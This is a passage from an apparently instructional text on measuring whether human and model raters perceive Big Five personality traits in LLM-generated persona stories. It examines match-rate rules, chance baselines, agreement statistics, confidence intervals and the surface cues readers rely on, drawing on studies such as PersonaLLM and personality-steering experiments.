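| F | 5, 1, 4, 4, 2 | 3.2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3.4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| H | 2, 5, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
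| I | 3, 2, 4, 2, 3 | 2.8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| J | 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

These ratings support match rates from 20% to 80%.

| What counts as a match | Calculation | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of 4 or 5; 3s are misses | 27 of 50 ratings | 54% |
| A rating of 4 or 5; 3s earn half a point | 33 of 50 ratings | 66% |
| A rating of 4 or 5; 3s drop out | 27 of 38 ratings | 71% |
| A story that at least three of the five readers rated 4 or 5 | 6 of 10 stories | 60% |
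| A story with more 4s and 5s than 1s and 2s | 8 of 10 stories | 80% |
| A story with an average above 3 | 8 of 10 stories | 80% |
| A story with an average of at least 4 | 2 of 10 stories | 20% |

Each of these rules is defensible. Requiring an average of at least 4 applies the threshold for a single rating to the whole panel, while requiring an average above 3 only means that readers must lean towards the extroverted side overall. Story G, with two 4s and three 3s, matches under two of the four rules for whole stories and does not match under the other two. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing the ratings can influence the result, so she should write the rule down before seeing them.

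Taking a majority vote can also raise the match rate as more readers are added, even if the stories stay the same. Suppose each reader judges a story correctly 68% of the time, the readers make their mistakes independently, and nobody answers 3. A majority of three readers is then right about 76% of the time, a majority of five about 81% and a majority of 21 about 96%. Going from three readers to 21 therefore raises the match rate by 20 points. A majority rate from five readers is not comparable with one from 21, or with the accuracy of individual readers.

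More ratings do not help if the cut-off is in the wrong place. In a study from another field, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a language model scored 232 research papers five times each. With a fixed cut-off of 6, kappa between the model's scores and the right answers was 0.046 with one score per paper and never rose above 0.052 however many scores were averaged, because averaging removes noise but does not move the scores up or down. When the researchers set the cut-off so that the share of papers above it matched the true share, kappa was 0.288 with one score and 0.349 with the average of two. The model could tell better papers from worse ones, but the fixed cut-off hid this. Persona raters who find nearly every narrator conscientious would cause the same problem.

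Asking which of two speakers shows more of the trait avoids the need for a cut-off, but researchers must still decide how to count "I don't know" answers. The best method's 78.7% in *FATE-5* excludes them. If they made up 5.2% of the answers for every method, as they did overall, counting them as wrong would lower the figure to about 74.6%, and counting them as coin flips would lower it to about 77.2%. Steering scored 78.5%, so even a small difference in how often workers answered "I don't know" could change which of the two methods came first.

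### The 32 stories in *PersonaLLM*

Jiang and colleagues made these choices early, in a study of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They created ten personas for each of the 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits. The model answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and its answers closely matched the prompted traits, with high and low personas scoring 4.2 to 6.3 standard deviations apart on every trait. It then wrote a personal story as each persona without mentioning the persona's traits.

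Despite the instruction not to name traits, about 32% of GPT-4's stories did so, as did 97% of GPT-3.5's, and the researchers then dropped GPT-3.5 from the human study. They used a word filter to remove stories containing terms such as "introvert" or "neurotic" and sampled one of the remaining stories for each combination, giving 16 high and 16 low stories for every trait. The filter checked only for trait names, so one extroverted narrator could still call himself "an individual who thrives in the company of others". It also seems to have missed at least one trait name, because a published example from a persona closed to experience describes the narrator's neighbour as "an extrovert".

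The readers were 39 people in the United States, nearly all of whom probably read one batch of eight stories. Ten readers rated each story, five who knew that an AI had written it and five who did not. The researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as positive, 1 and 2 as negative and 3 as neutral, and compared the result with the prompt.

Each cell of the table lists the figure for unaware readers first, then the figure for readers who knew about the AI. The correlation is between readers' ratings and the persona's own questionnaire score.

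| Trait | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy | Correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.17 | −0.03 / 0.03 |
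| Openness | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.22 / not significant | 0.04 / 0.08 |

Readers recognised extraversion well. Agreeableness was borderline for individual readers, though a majority vote of five did better, and individuals were close to chance on the other three traits. The accuracy of "up to 80%" that the abstract reports for some traits is roughly the majority figure for extraversion, the easiest trait. A single reader's accuracy would be closer to 0.68 for extraversion and 0.5 or below for the other traits.

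### Knowing that an AI wrote the story

Every accuracy figure in the table is lower for readers who knew that the author was an AI. The majority was right about extraversion in 27 of 32 stories when readers were unaware and in 23 when they knew. For agreeableness, the number fell from 22 to 17. Jiang and colleagues call the drop significant, but the evidence for any one trait is weak. The evidence for extraversion would be strongest if the unaware majority was right about the same 23 stories as the informed majority, plus four more. Even then, if knowing about the AI made no difference, all four stories would favor the same group one time in eight.

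The overall pattern across the five traits is more convincing. The majority of unaware readers was right in 104 of 160 judgements, compared with 83 for aware readers. The correlation for extraversion also fell from 0.64 to 0.42. However, each condition had a different group of only about 20 readers, so a few careless readers in one group could account for some of the gap.

Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the cut-off rather than from what readers perceived. For agreeableness, majority accuracy fell by 16 points but the correlation barely changed. Readers who knew about the AI gave higher agreeableness ratings on average (3.67 compared with 3.42), and their ratings varied less (a standard deviation of 0.84 compared with 1.15). They may have ranked the narrators much as the other readers did but rated more of the antagonistic ones 3 or 4, which counts as an error. The cut-off can't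 explain the fall for extraversion, where the ranking itself got worse.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues suggest that readers rely on beliefs about the author's identity and background as well as on the words. Consistent with this, readers who knew that an AI had written the stories found them less personal (3.99 compared with 4.32 out of 5), although their ratings of readability, coherence and believability hardly changed. Readers have less reason to wonder what an author is like if they know the author isn't a person.

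### An agreement figure that looks too low

The alpha of 0.11 for extraversion is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.64. If each reader's rating correlates 0.64 with the persona's questionnaire score and readers make their errors independently, two readers' ratings of the same story should correlate at about 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. An alpha that allows for the size of disagreements should therefore be around 0.4, or higher if readers also shared some other impression of the story.

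The reported significance levels count against one possible explanation, that the 0.64 describes the average of five ratings, which would correlate better with the persona than a single rating does. Jiang and colleagues report p < .005 for openness, where the correlation was 0.22. To be that significant, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.48 with 32 story averages, but only about 0.22 with 160 separate ratings.

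More likely, they calculated nominal alpha, which treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. An invented set of answers shows that this would be enough to explain the result.

| Persona | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extroverted | 2% | 6% | 17% | 31% | 44% |
| Introverted | 24% | 36% | 23% | 15% | 2% |

If half the stories are extroverted, these answers average 3.22, the same as the real ratings. Individual accuracy is 0.68 and the correlation with the persona is 0.64, both as published. The majority of five independent readers would be correct for about 85% of stories if a coin flip settles ties, compared with the published 84%. Interval alpha for these answers is 0.41, and nominal alpha is 0.11.

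Other patterns of answers could also fit the low figure, and a mistake in the original calculation would explain it too. The paper does not state which version of alpha it reports, so the cause is unclear, but anyone could recalculate the coefficient from the annotations Jiang and colleagues published. The cause matters mainly for extraversion. On the other four traits, correlations of 0.22 to 0.33 with the persona imply a correlation of only about 0.05 to 0.11 between readers, so low agreement is expected under any version of alpha.

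### What guessing would score

The early version of *PersonaLLM* describes accuracy on conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness as "worse than random (0.50)", and the later version describes it as close to random. Jiang and colleagues also use 0.5 as the random baseline in their slides. That baseline is right for a yes-or-no question, but their readers had five options. If a 3 counts as a miss, someone who picks a number from 1 to 5 at random scores only 40%, because two of the five numbers are on the correct side.

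Real raters don't answer at random, so a better baseline uses the answers they actually gave. Let h be the share of texts meant to be high in the trait, p₊ the share of all ratings that are 4 or 5, and p₋ the share that are 1 or 2. Raters who gave the same mix of answers without regard to the text would score

baseline = h × p₊ + (1 − h) × p₋

In *PersonaLLM*, half the stories are high in each trait, so the match rate expected from guessing is half the share of ratings that are not 3s. If a fifth of the ratings were 3s, guessing would give 0.40, about the same as the 0.41 for neuroticism. If more of them were 3s, 0.41 would be slightly better than guessing. The small positive correlation for neuroticism suggests that it was, and it would be odd for readers to do worse than chance.

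The formula also shows the problem with testing only one pole. If every text is meant to be extroverted, h is 1, and a rater who answers 4 to everything scores 100% without reading the texts. With equal numbers of extroverted and introverted texts, the same rater scores 50%.

A majority vote needs its own chance baseline. If five people answered at random on a five-point scale, a majority would choose the correct side in about 32% of stories. In about another 23%, the correct side would tie with either the wrong side or the middle option. Breaking those ties with a coin flip brings the total to about 43%. Comparing a majority rate with 50% is therefore too strict if raters guess evenly across the scale, but not if they rarely use the middle option.

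Even the calculated baseline is sometimes wrong because raters expect certain traits by default. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), language models played customers booking hotels and restaurants, each with one of ten trait poles. Two other language models judged each conversation and named the three most visible traits. Random choice would include the right trait 30% of the time. The judges exceeded that rate for eight traits, but they named introversion in only 28.3% of the conversations with introverted customers and "closed" in 3.1% of those with closed customers.

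Shoaeinaeini and colleagues then generated 100 restaurant conversations with a customer who had no persona. One of the automatic judges described the customer as emotionally stable in 74% of them and as conscientious in the other 26%. So 30% is too low a bar for stability, which this judge tends to assign anyway, and probably too high a bar for a trait it almost never assigns. People have defaults too. *PersonaLLM*'s unaware readers gave an average rating of 3.86 for conscientiousness, although half the personas were unconscientious.

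### An interval over texts

The 0.84 for extraversion comes from 27 correct verdicts on 32 stories. Another 32 stories from the same prompts would probably give a different number, and a confidence interval shows how different it could plausibly be. The usual formula takes the observed share p and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 27 of 32, the formula gives an interval of 0.72 to 0.97. It assumes that the share would be normally distributed across repeated studies, which is a poor approximation when n is small or p is near 0 or 1. If readers had been right about all 32 stories, the interval would run from 1 to 1, wrongly implying that no further story could fail.

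Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmark results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards one half and never leaves the range from 0 to 1:

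(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for 27 of 32 is 0.68 to 0.93, and for 32 of 32 it would be 0.89 to 1. For agreeableness, with 22 of 32, the interval is 0.51 to 0.82, which barely excludes one half. For conscientiousness and neuroticism, with 19 each, it is 0.42 to 0.74, which includes one half. The study therefore shows that groups of readers recognised extraversion, but not whether they recognised conscientiousness.

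The five ratings of each narrator are not separate tests of the prompt, since an unusually loud narrator can affect all five. If the five readers always agreed, the 160 individual ratings would contain no more information than 32. Treating all 160 as independent would therefore give a narrower interval than the data justify, about 0.60 to 0.75 for the individual accuracy of 0.68. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with groups of benchmark questions about a single passage. The standard correction for grouped data also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

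An interval over texts still treats the raters as fixed, so it shows how the result might vary with new texts but not with new raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) resampled raters as well as items and got higher p-values, so some differences look less certain once a study allows for the choice of raters. It also found that collecting more ratings per item can be an efficient way to reach significance. More raters would have helped very little in *FATE-5*, where each dialogue already had about 20, but a study with three or five raters per text has more to gain from adding them.

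### What to report with a match rate

Suppose the researcher with the ten extroverted stories reports the 80% from her table, counting a story as a match if it has more 4s and 5s than 1s and 2s. To find out how much the 80% depends on the persona, she has the same model write ten stories with an introverted persona and ten with no persona. The same five readers rate all of them without knowing which is which.

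| Persona in the prompt | Judged extroverted | Tied | Judged introverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extroverted | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Introverted | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| None | 7 | 1 | 2 |

This is a confusion table, which compares the persona the developers intended with the one the raters perceived. Here it shows that the prompt worked poorly. Seven of the ten stories without a persona already sounded extroverted, and the instruction to be extroverted added only one more. The instruction to be introverted failed more often than it worked. Across both personas, raters perceived the intended one in 12 of 20 stories, or 60%. The 80% match rate for the extroverted persona would be a good result if only three of the stories without a persona and one of the stories meant to be introverted had sounded extroverted.

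A single accuracy figure can hide this lopsidedness even when a study includes both poles. Jiang and colleagues published examples of stories whose traits readers had recognised relatively well. Among these, all five readers recognised the conscientious narrator, but only two recognised the unconscientious one, who had planned a company retreat with no schedule. A confusion table for each trait would show whether the low accuracy on conscientiousness came mostly from stories with unconscientious narrators, as the high average rating suggests.

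The researcher should also publish the number of 3s, so that readers can work out the baseline and recalculate the rate under another rule. She needs to report an interval for the rate too. For eight of ten stories, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, so ten stories would be too few to show that the persona usually comes across, even if the other two rows of the table had been better.

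## How readers infer a trait, and the surface cues they use

A match rate shows how often readers perceive the target trait, but not what in the text led them to it. Suppose a narrator writes, "I was at my desk by seven with the quarterly figures." Many readers would infer from the desk, the early hour and the figures that she is conscientious, but she may have come in early because the figures were three weeks late. These details are surface cues, which are words, topics or features of style that signal a trait to readers whether or not the writer has it.

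### The lens model

Psychologists often describe such inferences with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik was studying vision, where people can't perceive an object's size or distance directly and have to work it out from what reaches the eye. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes how later researchers extended the model to doctors, investors and weather forecasters, who use cues they can observe to judge something they can't. In an early example from 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their answers to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

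In the lens model of personality judgment, cues in a text link the writer's trait to readers' ratings of it. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the trait. For example, it is high if people who write more about work are more conscientious. Cue use is the correlation between the cue and the ratings, so it is high if readers rate those people as more conscientious. Accuracy is the correlation between the ratings and the trait.

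Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects these quantities:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here rₐ is accuracy. Rₑ is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the trait, and Rₛ is how closely a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the reader's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums, which is high if the reader gives each cue about the weight it deserves. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It can be above 0 if the reader has noticed a valid cue that the researcher did not list. If C is 0, accuracy is G × Rₑ × Rₛ, so a low value for any of the three makes the ratings inaccurate.

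Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks, in which average accuracy was 0.55 and average G was 0.81. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more than three, and a page of prose contains far more cues than that.

### How raters can agree and be wrong

Suppose ten readers rate the conscientiousness of 100 people from their diary entries. The researchers know from the writers and their friends how conscientious each writer is, and they count two cues that are uncorrelated with each other.

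| Cue | Validity | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of work | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Mentions of finishing something early | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Since the cues are uncorrelated, Rₑ is √(0² + 0.5²) = 0.50 and Rₛ is √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.91. G is (0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.50 × 0.91) = 0.11. If C is 0, each reader's accuracy is 0.11 × 0.50 × 0.91 = 0.05.

If all ten readers use the cues in this way and their remaining errors are independent, any two readers' ratings correlate at Rₛ², or 0.82. The average of all ten ratings then has a reliability of 0.98 by the Spearman-Brown formula. But this average still correlates with the writers' conscientiousness at only about 0.05, because the readers have measured how much people write about work. A reader who rated only early finishing could reach a correlation of 0.50.

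### Four steps to an accurate judgement

According to the psychologist David Funder's *Accurate Personality Judgment*, a judgement is accurate when relevant behaviour is available to a judge, who detects it and uses it correctly. Suppose a conscientious man writes about his holiday. He must have done something relevant, such as checking the passports twice, and he must mention it. The reader must then notice that detail among the beaches and restaurants, and take it as a sign of care and not of anxiety. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only about 41% of the time.

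Agreement between judges doesn't depend on all four steps. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes a test of this by Funder and Melinda Blackman, in which judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and described one of the speakers. Agreement among the judges was 0.24 after 5 minutes and 0.26 after 30, while their agreement with the speakers' self-descriptions rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder argues that judges start from the same superficial stereotypes, so they agree even if they are largely wrong, and discard the stereotypes as they see more of the person. The gain in accuracy was small, but a persona rater who reads one short story has even less chance to revise a first impression.

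### Strangers judged from their writing

*You are what you tweet* (Qiu, Lin and colleagues, 2012) describes a real case similar to the invented diaries. The researchers collected a month of tweets from 142 people who had filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Eight students read each person's tweets, without pictures or profile details, and filled in the same questionnaire about the writer. Software counted how often each person used words from categories such as work, anger and family.

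*Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN* (Tskhay and Rule, 2014) combined such studies, including eight or nine per trait that used only written text. The table's accuracy figures are for judges' averaged ratings, and its agreement figures for written text are for a single judge.

| Trait | Tweets: agreement, one judge / average of eight | Tweets: accuracy | Written text: agreement | Written text: accuracy |
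|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 / 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 / 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Neuroticism | 0.16 / 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Openness | 0.07 / 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The students' average ratings of conscientiousness were fairly reliable, at 0.69, but almost unrelated to how the writers described themselves. Work words help explain why, because they correlated at 0.50 with the students' ratings but at −0.06 with the writers' self-reports. Swearing showed a similar pattern, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.09. No category of words correlated significantly with self-reported conscientiousness, so the students had few valid cues to use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people avoid tweeting about work for fear of seeming boring.

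The students did better on neuroticism, where they relied largely on valid cues. They also seem to have guessed the writers' age, gender and ethnicity. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted for these, 27 of the 70 significant correlations between words and ratings were no longer significant. A weakness of the study is that it judged accuracy only against the writers' self-reports, which may be wrong in places where the students were right.

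In *Tell me a story and I will tell you who you are!*, Nestler, Egloff and colleagues (2010) asked 79 people to write a short story containing five given words. Readers agreed with one another on all five traits but were accurate only on openness and agreeableness. A second sample of 126 writers gave the same results. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' readers found extraversion the easiest trait to recognise in GPT-4's stories and openness the hardest. Perhaps a person's sociability is hard to see in a story that must include five arbitrary words, while a model told to be extroverted can write about a party. But the two studies differ in many other ways. Tskhay and Rule's average for extraversion also shows that readers can sometimes detect it in human writing, although that average is uncertain (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.65).

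Accuracy also depends on what people write about. Holleran and Mehl (2008), in *Let me read your mind*, had nine judges read essays in which 90 people wrote whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. The judges were accurate on all five traits, though somewhat less so on extraversion and openness, according to the magazine The Psychologist. Borkenau, Mosch and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of Judgments of Personality Based on Textual Information*, gave 130 strangers essays by 208 students on their hobbies, friends, family, studies and plans. The strangers' impressions best matched descriptions by the students' acquaintances on openness, but accuracy varied with the information the strangers received.

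*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence on words and personality, combining 31 samples totalling 85,724 people. On average, 52 word categories explained 5.1% of the variation in people's self-reported traits but 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings. Of the 260 possible links between a word category and a trait, only 20 held for both self-reports and observer ratings.

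As a rough check, we can put these figures into the lens equation, treating the observers as readers. The square roots of 0.051 and 0.385 give an Rₑ of 0.23 and an Rₛ of 0.62. Even if readers weighted every category perfectly, their accuracy from word categories alone would be about 0.23 × 0.62 = 0.14. They can do better only by using information that word counts don't capture, such as what the writer did.

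### When an instruction takes the trait's place

When the lens model is applied to generated text, the developers' instruction takes the place of the writer's trait. What a person writes in a diary depends on her job, her mood and what happened that week, so her traits account for only a little of it. A model told to be conscientious has no real events to report, so it can fill the entry with whatever its training text associates with the word. Many readers have the same associations because they have read the same kinds of text.

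Suppose the ten readers from the diary example now rate generated entries, using the cues as before. In these entries, mentions of work correlate at 0.9 with the instruction and mentions of early finishing at 0.1. The validities now equal the readers' weights, so G is 1, and Rₑ and Rₛ are both 0.91. Accuracy rises from 0.05 to 0.82 because the model has produced the cues the readers already relied on, not because they have become better at judging character.

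*Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* found few cues related to people's actual traits, but quite a few that judges used. In generated text, a persona instruction can make any of the unrelated cues valid, at least for inferring what the instruction was. We therefore can't use a high match rate for generated text as evidence that readers can judge people, or their poor record with people as evidence that they will fail with personas.

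### Five kinds of surface cue

Suppose the target trait is extraversion. Each of these sentences might raise a reader's rating, although someone else could easily have written it.

| Cue | Example | Who else might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Trait word | "I'm the outgoing one in my family." | Someone from a family of recluses |
| Topic | "The wedding had two hundred guests." | A guest who hid in the cloakroom |
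| Emotional tone | "It was a glorious morning and I felt wonderful." | A contented hermit |
| Punctuation | "See you at six!!!" | Someone whose friends all write this way |
| Exaggeration | "I've hugged everyone in this town twice." | A writer making fun of extroverts |

Trait words are the easiest cue to recognise, and some come straight from the prompt, as the highlighted words in Molchanova and colleagues' study showed. Topics are harder to deal with because they are sometimes real evidence of a trait. For example, someone who writes about four parties in a week has probably been to some parties.

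Emotional tone can help readers judge one trait but mislead them about another. In the tweets Qiu and colleagues studied, positive emotion words were a valid cue to extraversion (0.28), and readers used them to judge it (0.22). Readers relied on the same words even more to judge agreeableness (0.33), although their validity for that trait was only 0.05. A persona prompt that makes a model cheerful could therefore raise its ratings on both traits.

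Punctuation matters less in principle, since researchers can standardise it without changing a word. Exaggeration is the hardest cue to remove because it may run through the whole text.

### Caricature

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares real respondents' answers to the European Social Survey with those of models answering as simulated people. A real person's answer is partly predictable from facts about her and partly individual to her. The models left out the individual part and gave too much weight to facts related in meaning to the question, much as a caricature exaggerates the features that identify someone and leaves out the rest.

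Suppose the persona goes to church every week and the question is about divorce. Real churchgoers disagree about divorce for many reasons that aren't in any profile. A model that gives too much weight to the word "church" will produce the same answer for nearly all of them.

An extroverted narrator who never has a quiet evening is a caricature, but one that raises the match rate. Readers are more likely to give a 5 to a narrator who hugs everyone in town than to one who sees friends on Fridays and reads on Sundays, though the second may well be closer to most extroverted people. Developers who choose the prompt with the highest match rate could therefore be choosing the one that produces the worst caricature. To check, they can mix in texts by people whose extraversion they have measured and ask readers how likely it is that a real person wrote each text.

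The evidence for caricature is recent but indirect, since it concerns survey answers and not stories. But it fits Molchanova and colleagues' finding that models have trouble expressing a moderate level of a trait.

### Mistaken cues to AI authorship

Readers also rely on cues when they decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises earlier research in which readers performed close to chance. In work from 2023, readers took first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, but a language model can easily produce both. A 2025 study found that only people who often used language models for their own writing could detect AI text reliably.

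These results may not hold for newer models. Laubrock used German chat messages by students and by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all cut to 25 words. Some of the AI messages imitated a particular student's style, and the models had revised them after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. Even so, people in a separate experiment distinguished AI messages from human ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82. This means that in a random pair of one AI and one human message, the AI message would seem more AI-like 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

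So readers are not always close to chance with models from 2026. However, this is one experiment on very short messages in one language, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. We also can't tell from the result which cues the readers used, or whether they still trusted first-person anecdotes.

Readers' ratings can change when they know an AI wrote the text, so persona studies that hide AI authorship can be affected if some raters guess it. A first-person story full of family memories may convince a rater who rarely uses chatbots that a person wrote it, but not a rater who uses them every day. Researchers could ask raters at the end of the study who they think wrote the text and how often they use language models, then compare the ratings of those who guessed correctly with the rest.

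### Spreadsheets and conscientiousness

A recent steering experiment shows how much a single topic might contribute to a high detection rate. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) steered a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They compared its internal activations on prompts for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features with more recognisable meanings, to find the features that differed most. They then strengthened some of these features and weakened others while the model wrote.

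Courtis and Hu searched for the settings that made the text most similar to reference texts showing the trait, with a penalty for lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test. This search is likely to favour surface cues, because a text can resemble a conscientious person's writing by covering the same subjects. They acknowledge that their similarity measure may not distinguish discussing a trait from demonstrating it.

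For the main test, Courtis and Hu generated 20 pairs of journal posts per trait, one steered and one unsteered. The judges saw the trait's name and a description, then picked the post that showed more of the trait. Two older language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, judged the pairs in 200 trials of 20 evaluations for each trait, and people followed the same process. Courtis and Hu counted a result as correct if judges picked the steered post more than 80% of the time, incorrect if they picked it less than 20% of the time, and "mid confidence" for anything in between.

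| Trait | Correct, people | Correct, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 98% | 94% |
| Neuroticism | 95% | 92% |
| Extraversion | 65% | 74% |
| Agreeableness | 58% | 78% |
| Openness | 30% | 50% |

It isn't clear whether the 80% rule applied to each pair or to each trial of 20 evaluations. Trials seem more likely, because 20 pairs could give only multiples of 5%, not 98% or 58%. A judge would then need at least 17 correct choices out of 20 to pass a trial. Someone guessing would pass about once in 800 trials, so the 30% for openness would be far above chance. If every choice had the same probability of being right, 30% of trials would pass when judges were right about 77% of the time, and 98% would pass when they were right about 95% of the time. The two traits would then differ by about 18 points in judges' accuracy, compared with 68 points in the share of trials passed.

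Courtis and Hu don't report how many raters they used, how they recruited them or how much the raters agreed. Without the number of raters, we can't calculate a confidence interval that allows for differences between them. A handful of colleagues may also have produced the 98%.

One published excerpt from a text steered towards conscientiousness begins, "Work is kind of a mess today." The narrator is stuck in a maze of deadlines but rather loves it, and describes "staring at these spreadsheets and spreadsheets, like it's some kind of therapy". Nothing in the excerpt shows her planning ahead, keeping a promise or finishing a task, and if anything, the mess and the deadlines suggest the opposite. But the description given to the judges listed "work-related experiences" as part of conscientiousness, so anyone who followed it would have had reason to pick this text.

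Words about work also misled the students in Qiu and colleagues' study. We can't tell from one excerpt how many of the 20 steered texts were about work, and others may have shown more careful behaviour. Courtis and Hu could check this by counting work words in both texts of every pair and seeing whether the result holds for pairs with similar counts.

Openness may have scored low for a similar reason. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models already sound open, which leaves steering little to add. Their prompt may also have contributed. They asked the model for "a broad and varied view" of the person's experience, and the judges' description of openness included a preference for varied experiences, so the unsteered text would already have contained one of the expected cues.

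Steering can also make text strange, as it did in *FATE-5*, and Courtis and Hu found that coherence collapsed at high steering strengths. They write that better detection shows that the model displays or suppresses behaviour and language associated with a trait, but not necessarily that it has more or less of the trait "in the psychological sense".

### Finding out which cues readers use

A correlation between a cue and the ratings doesn't prove that readers used the cue. People who tweet about work may also write in longer, more formal sentences, and the students may have responded to that style. Researchers who study generated text can test this more easily, because they can change one feature of a text and have new readers rate it.

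The simplest change is to mask trait words, as Molchanova and colleagues did. A stricter version would also replace paraphrases of the trait and any word that appears in the prompt or in the raters' description of the trait. Rewriting the sentence is better than leaving a blank, since readers can guess the missing word in "I'm a very ____ person, so I made a list." If the match rate falls from 85% to 60% after the change, much of the original rate depended on the narrator describing herself.

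Another control is to hold the topic fixed. Researchers could ask a conscientious and an unconscientious persona to narrate the same situation, such as an afternoon spent on a budget spreadsheet. One might check the totals before sending the file, while the other sends it with a column missing. If readers can still tell the two apart, they are not relying on the topic. But choosing a topic can be part of a trait, especially openness, since an interest in unfamiliar art is close to the definition of that trait, so it makes sense to report match rates for both free and fixed topics.

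Researchers can also compare readers with a word-count classifier. *Personality Vector* (2025) had each model write a 300-word self-introduction, then scored each trait by averaging the word categories that earlier studies had linked to it. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) uses word counts and a trained classifier, both of which ignore the surrounding dialogue. If such a program identifies the target trait as often as readers do, the readers may not have needed to understand the story.

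We can't settle this from the totals alone. Suppose a classifier picks the more conscientious text in 80 of 100 pairs, and readers in each of two studies pick it in 85.

| Readers' correct choices | 80 pairs the classifier got right | 20 pairs it got wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Study B | 70 | 15 | 85 |

In study A, readers correctly judged only half of the pairs that the classifier got wrong, no better than guessing. In study B, they correctly judged three-quarters, so they probably noticed something that the word counts didn't capture. With only 20 such pairs, the Wilson interval for study B runs from 53% to 89%, so a real study would need more pairs.

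The classifier has to suit the kind of text. *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic* (Mehl, Robbins and Holleran, 2012) compared 90 people's recorded conversations with their private stream-of-consciousness essays and found that the links between words and traits depended heavily on context. A word list based on diaries might therefore do badly on dialogue, which would make readers look more perceptive than they are. And because word categories predict observers' ratings much better than self-reports, a high score from such a program is mainly evidence of how a text will strike readers.

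Finally, researchers can write some texts that mention a trait without showing it, and others that show it without mentioning it. This example uses invented average ratings for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Shows reliable behaviour | Doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the trait | "I'm organised, so I paid the rent two days early." (4.6) | "I'm organised, and the rent is somewhere on my list." (3.8) |
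| Doesn't mention it | "I paid the rent two days early." (3.6) | "The rent is somewhere on my list." (2.2) |

Adding "I'm organised" raises the rating by 1.0 when the narrator pays her rent early and by 1.6 when she doesn't, an average of 1.3. Paying early raises it by 0.8 when she says she's organised and by 1.4 when she doesn't, an average of 1.1. These readers give slightly more weight to what the narrator calls herself than to what she does. A developer who saw such a result would know that a prompt could earn high ratings just by making the model praise its own habits.

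### Why relying on cues is not an error

People can observe a trait only through what someone says and does, and Funder's account treats these cues as the route to an accurate judgement. In the study by Nestler and colleagues, readers judged openness and agreeableness accurately because they used valid cues correctly. Judgements about people also depend on words and topics, so it would be unfair to dismiss persona ratings for depending on them.

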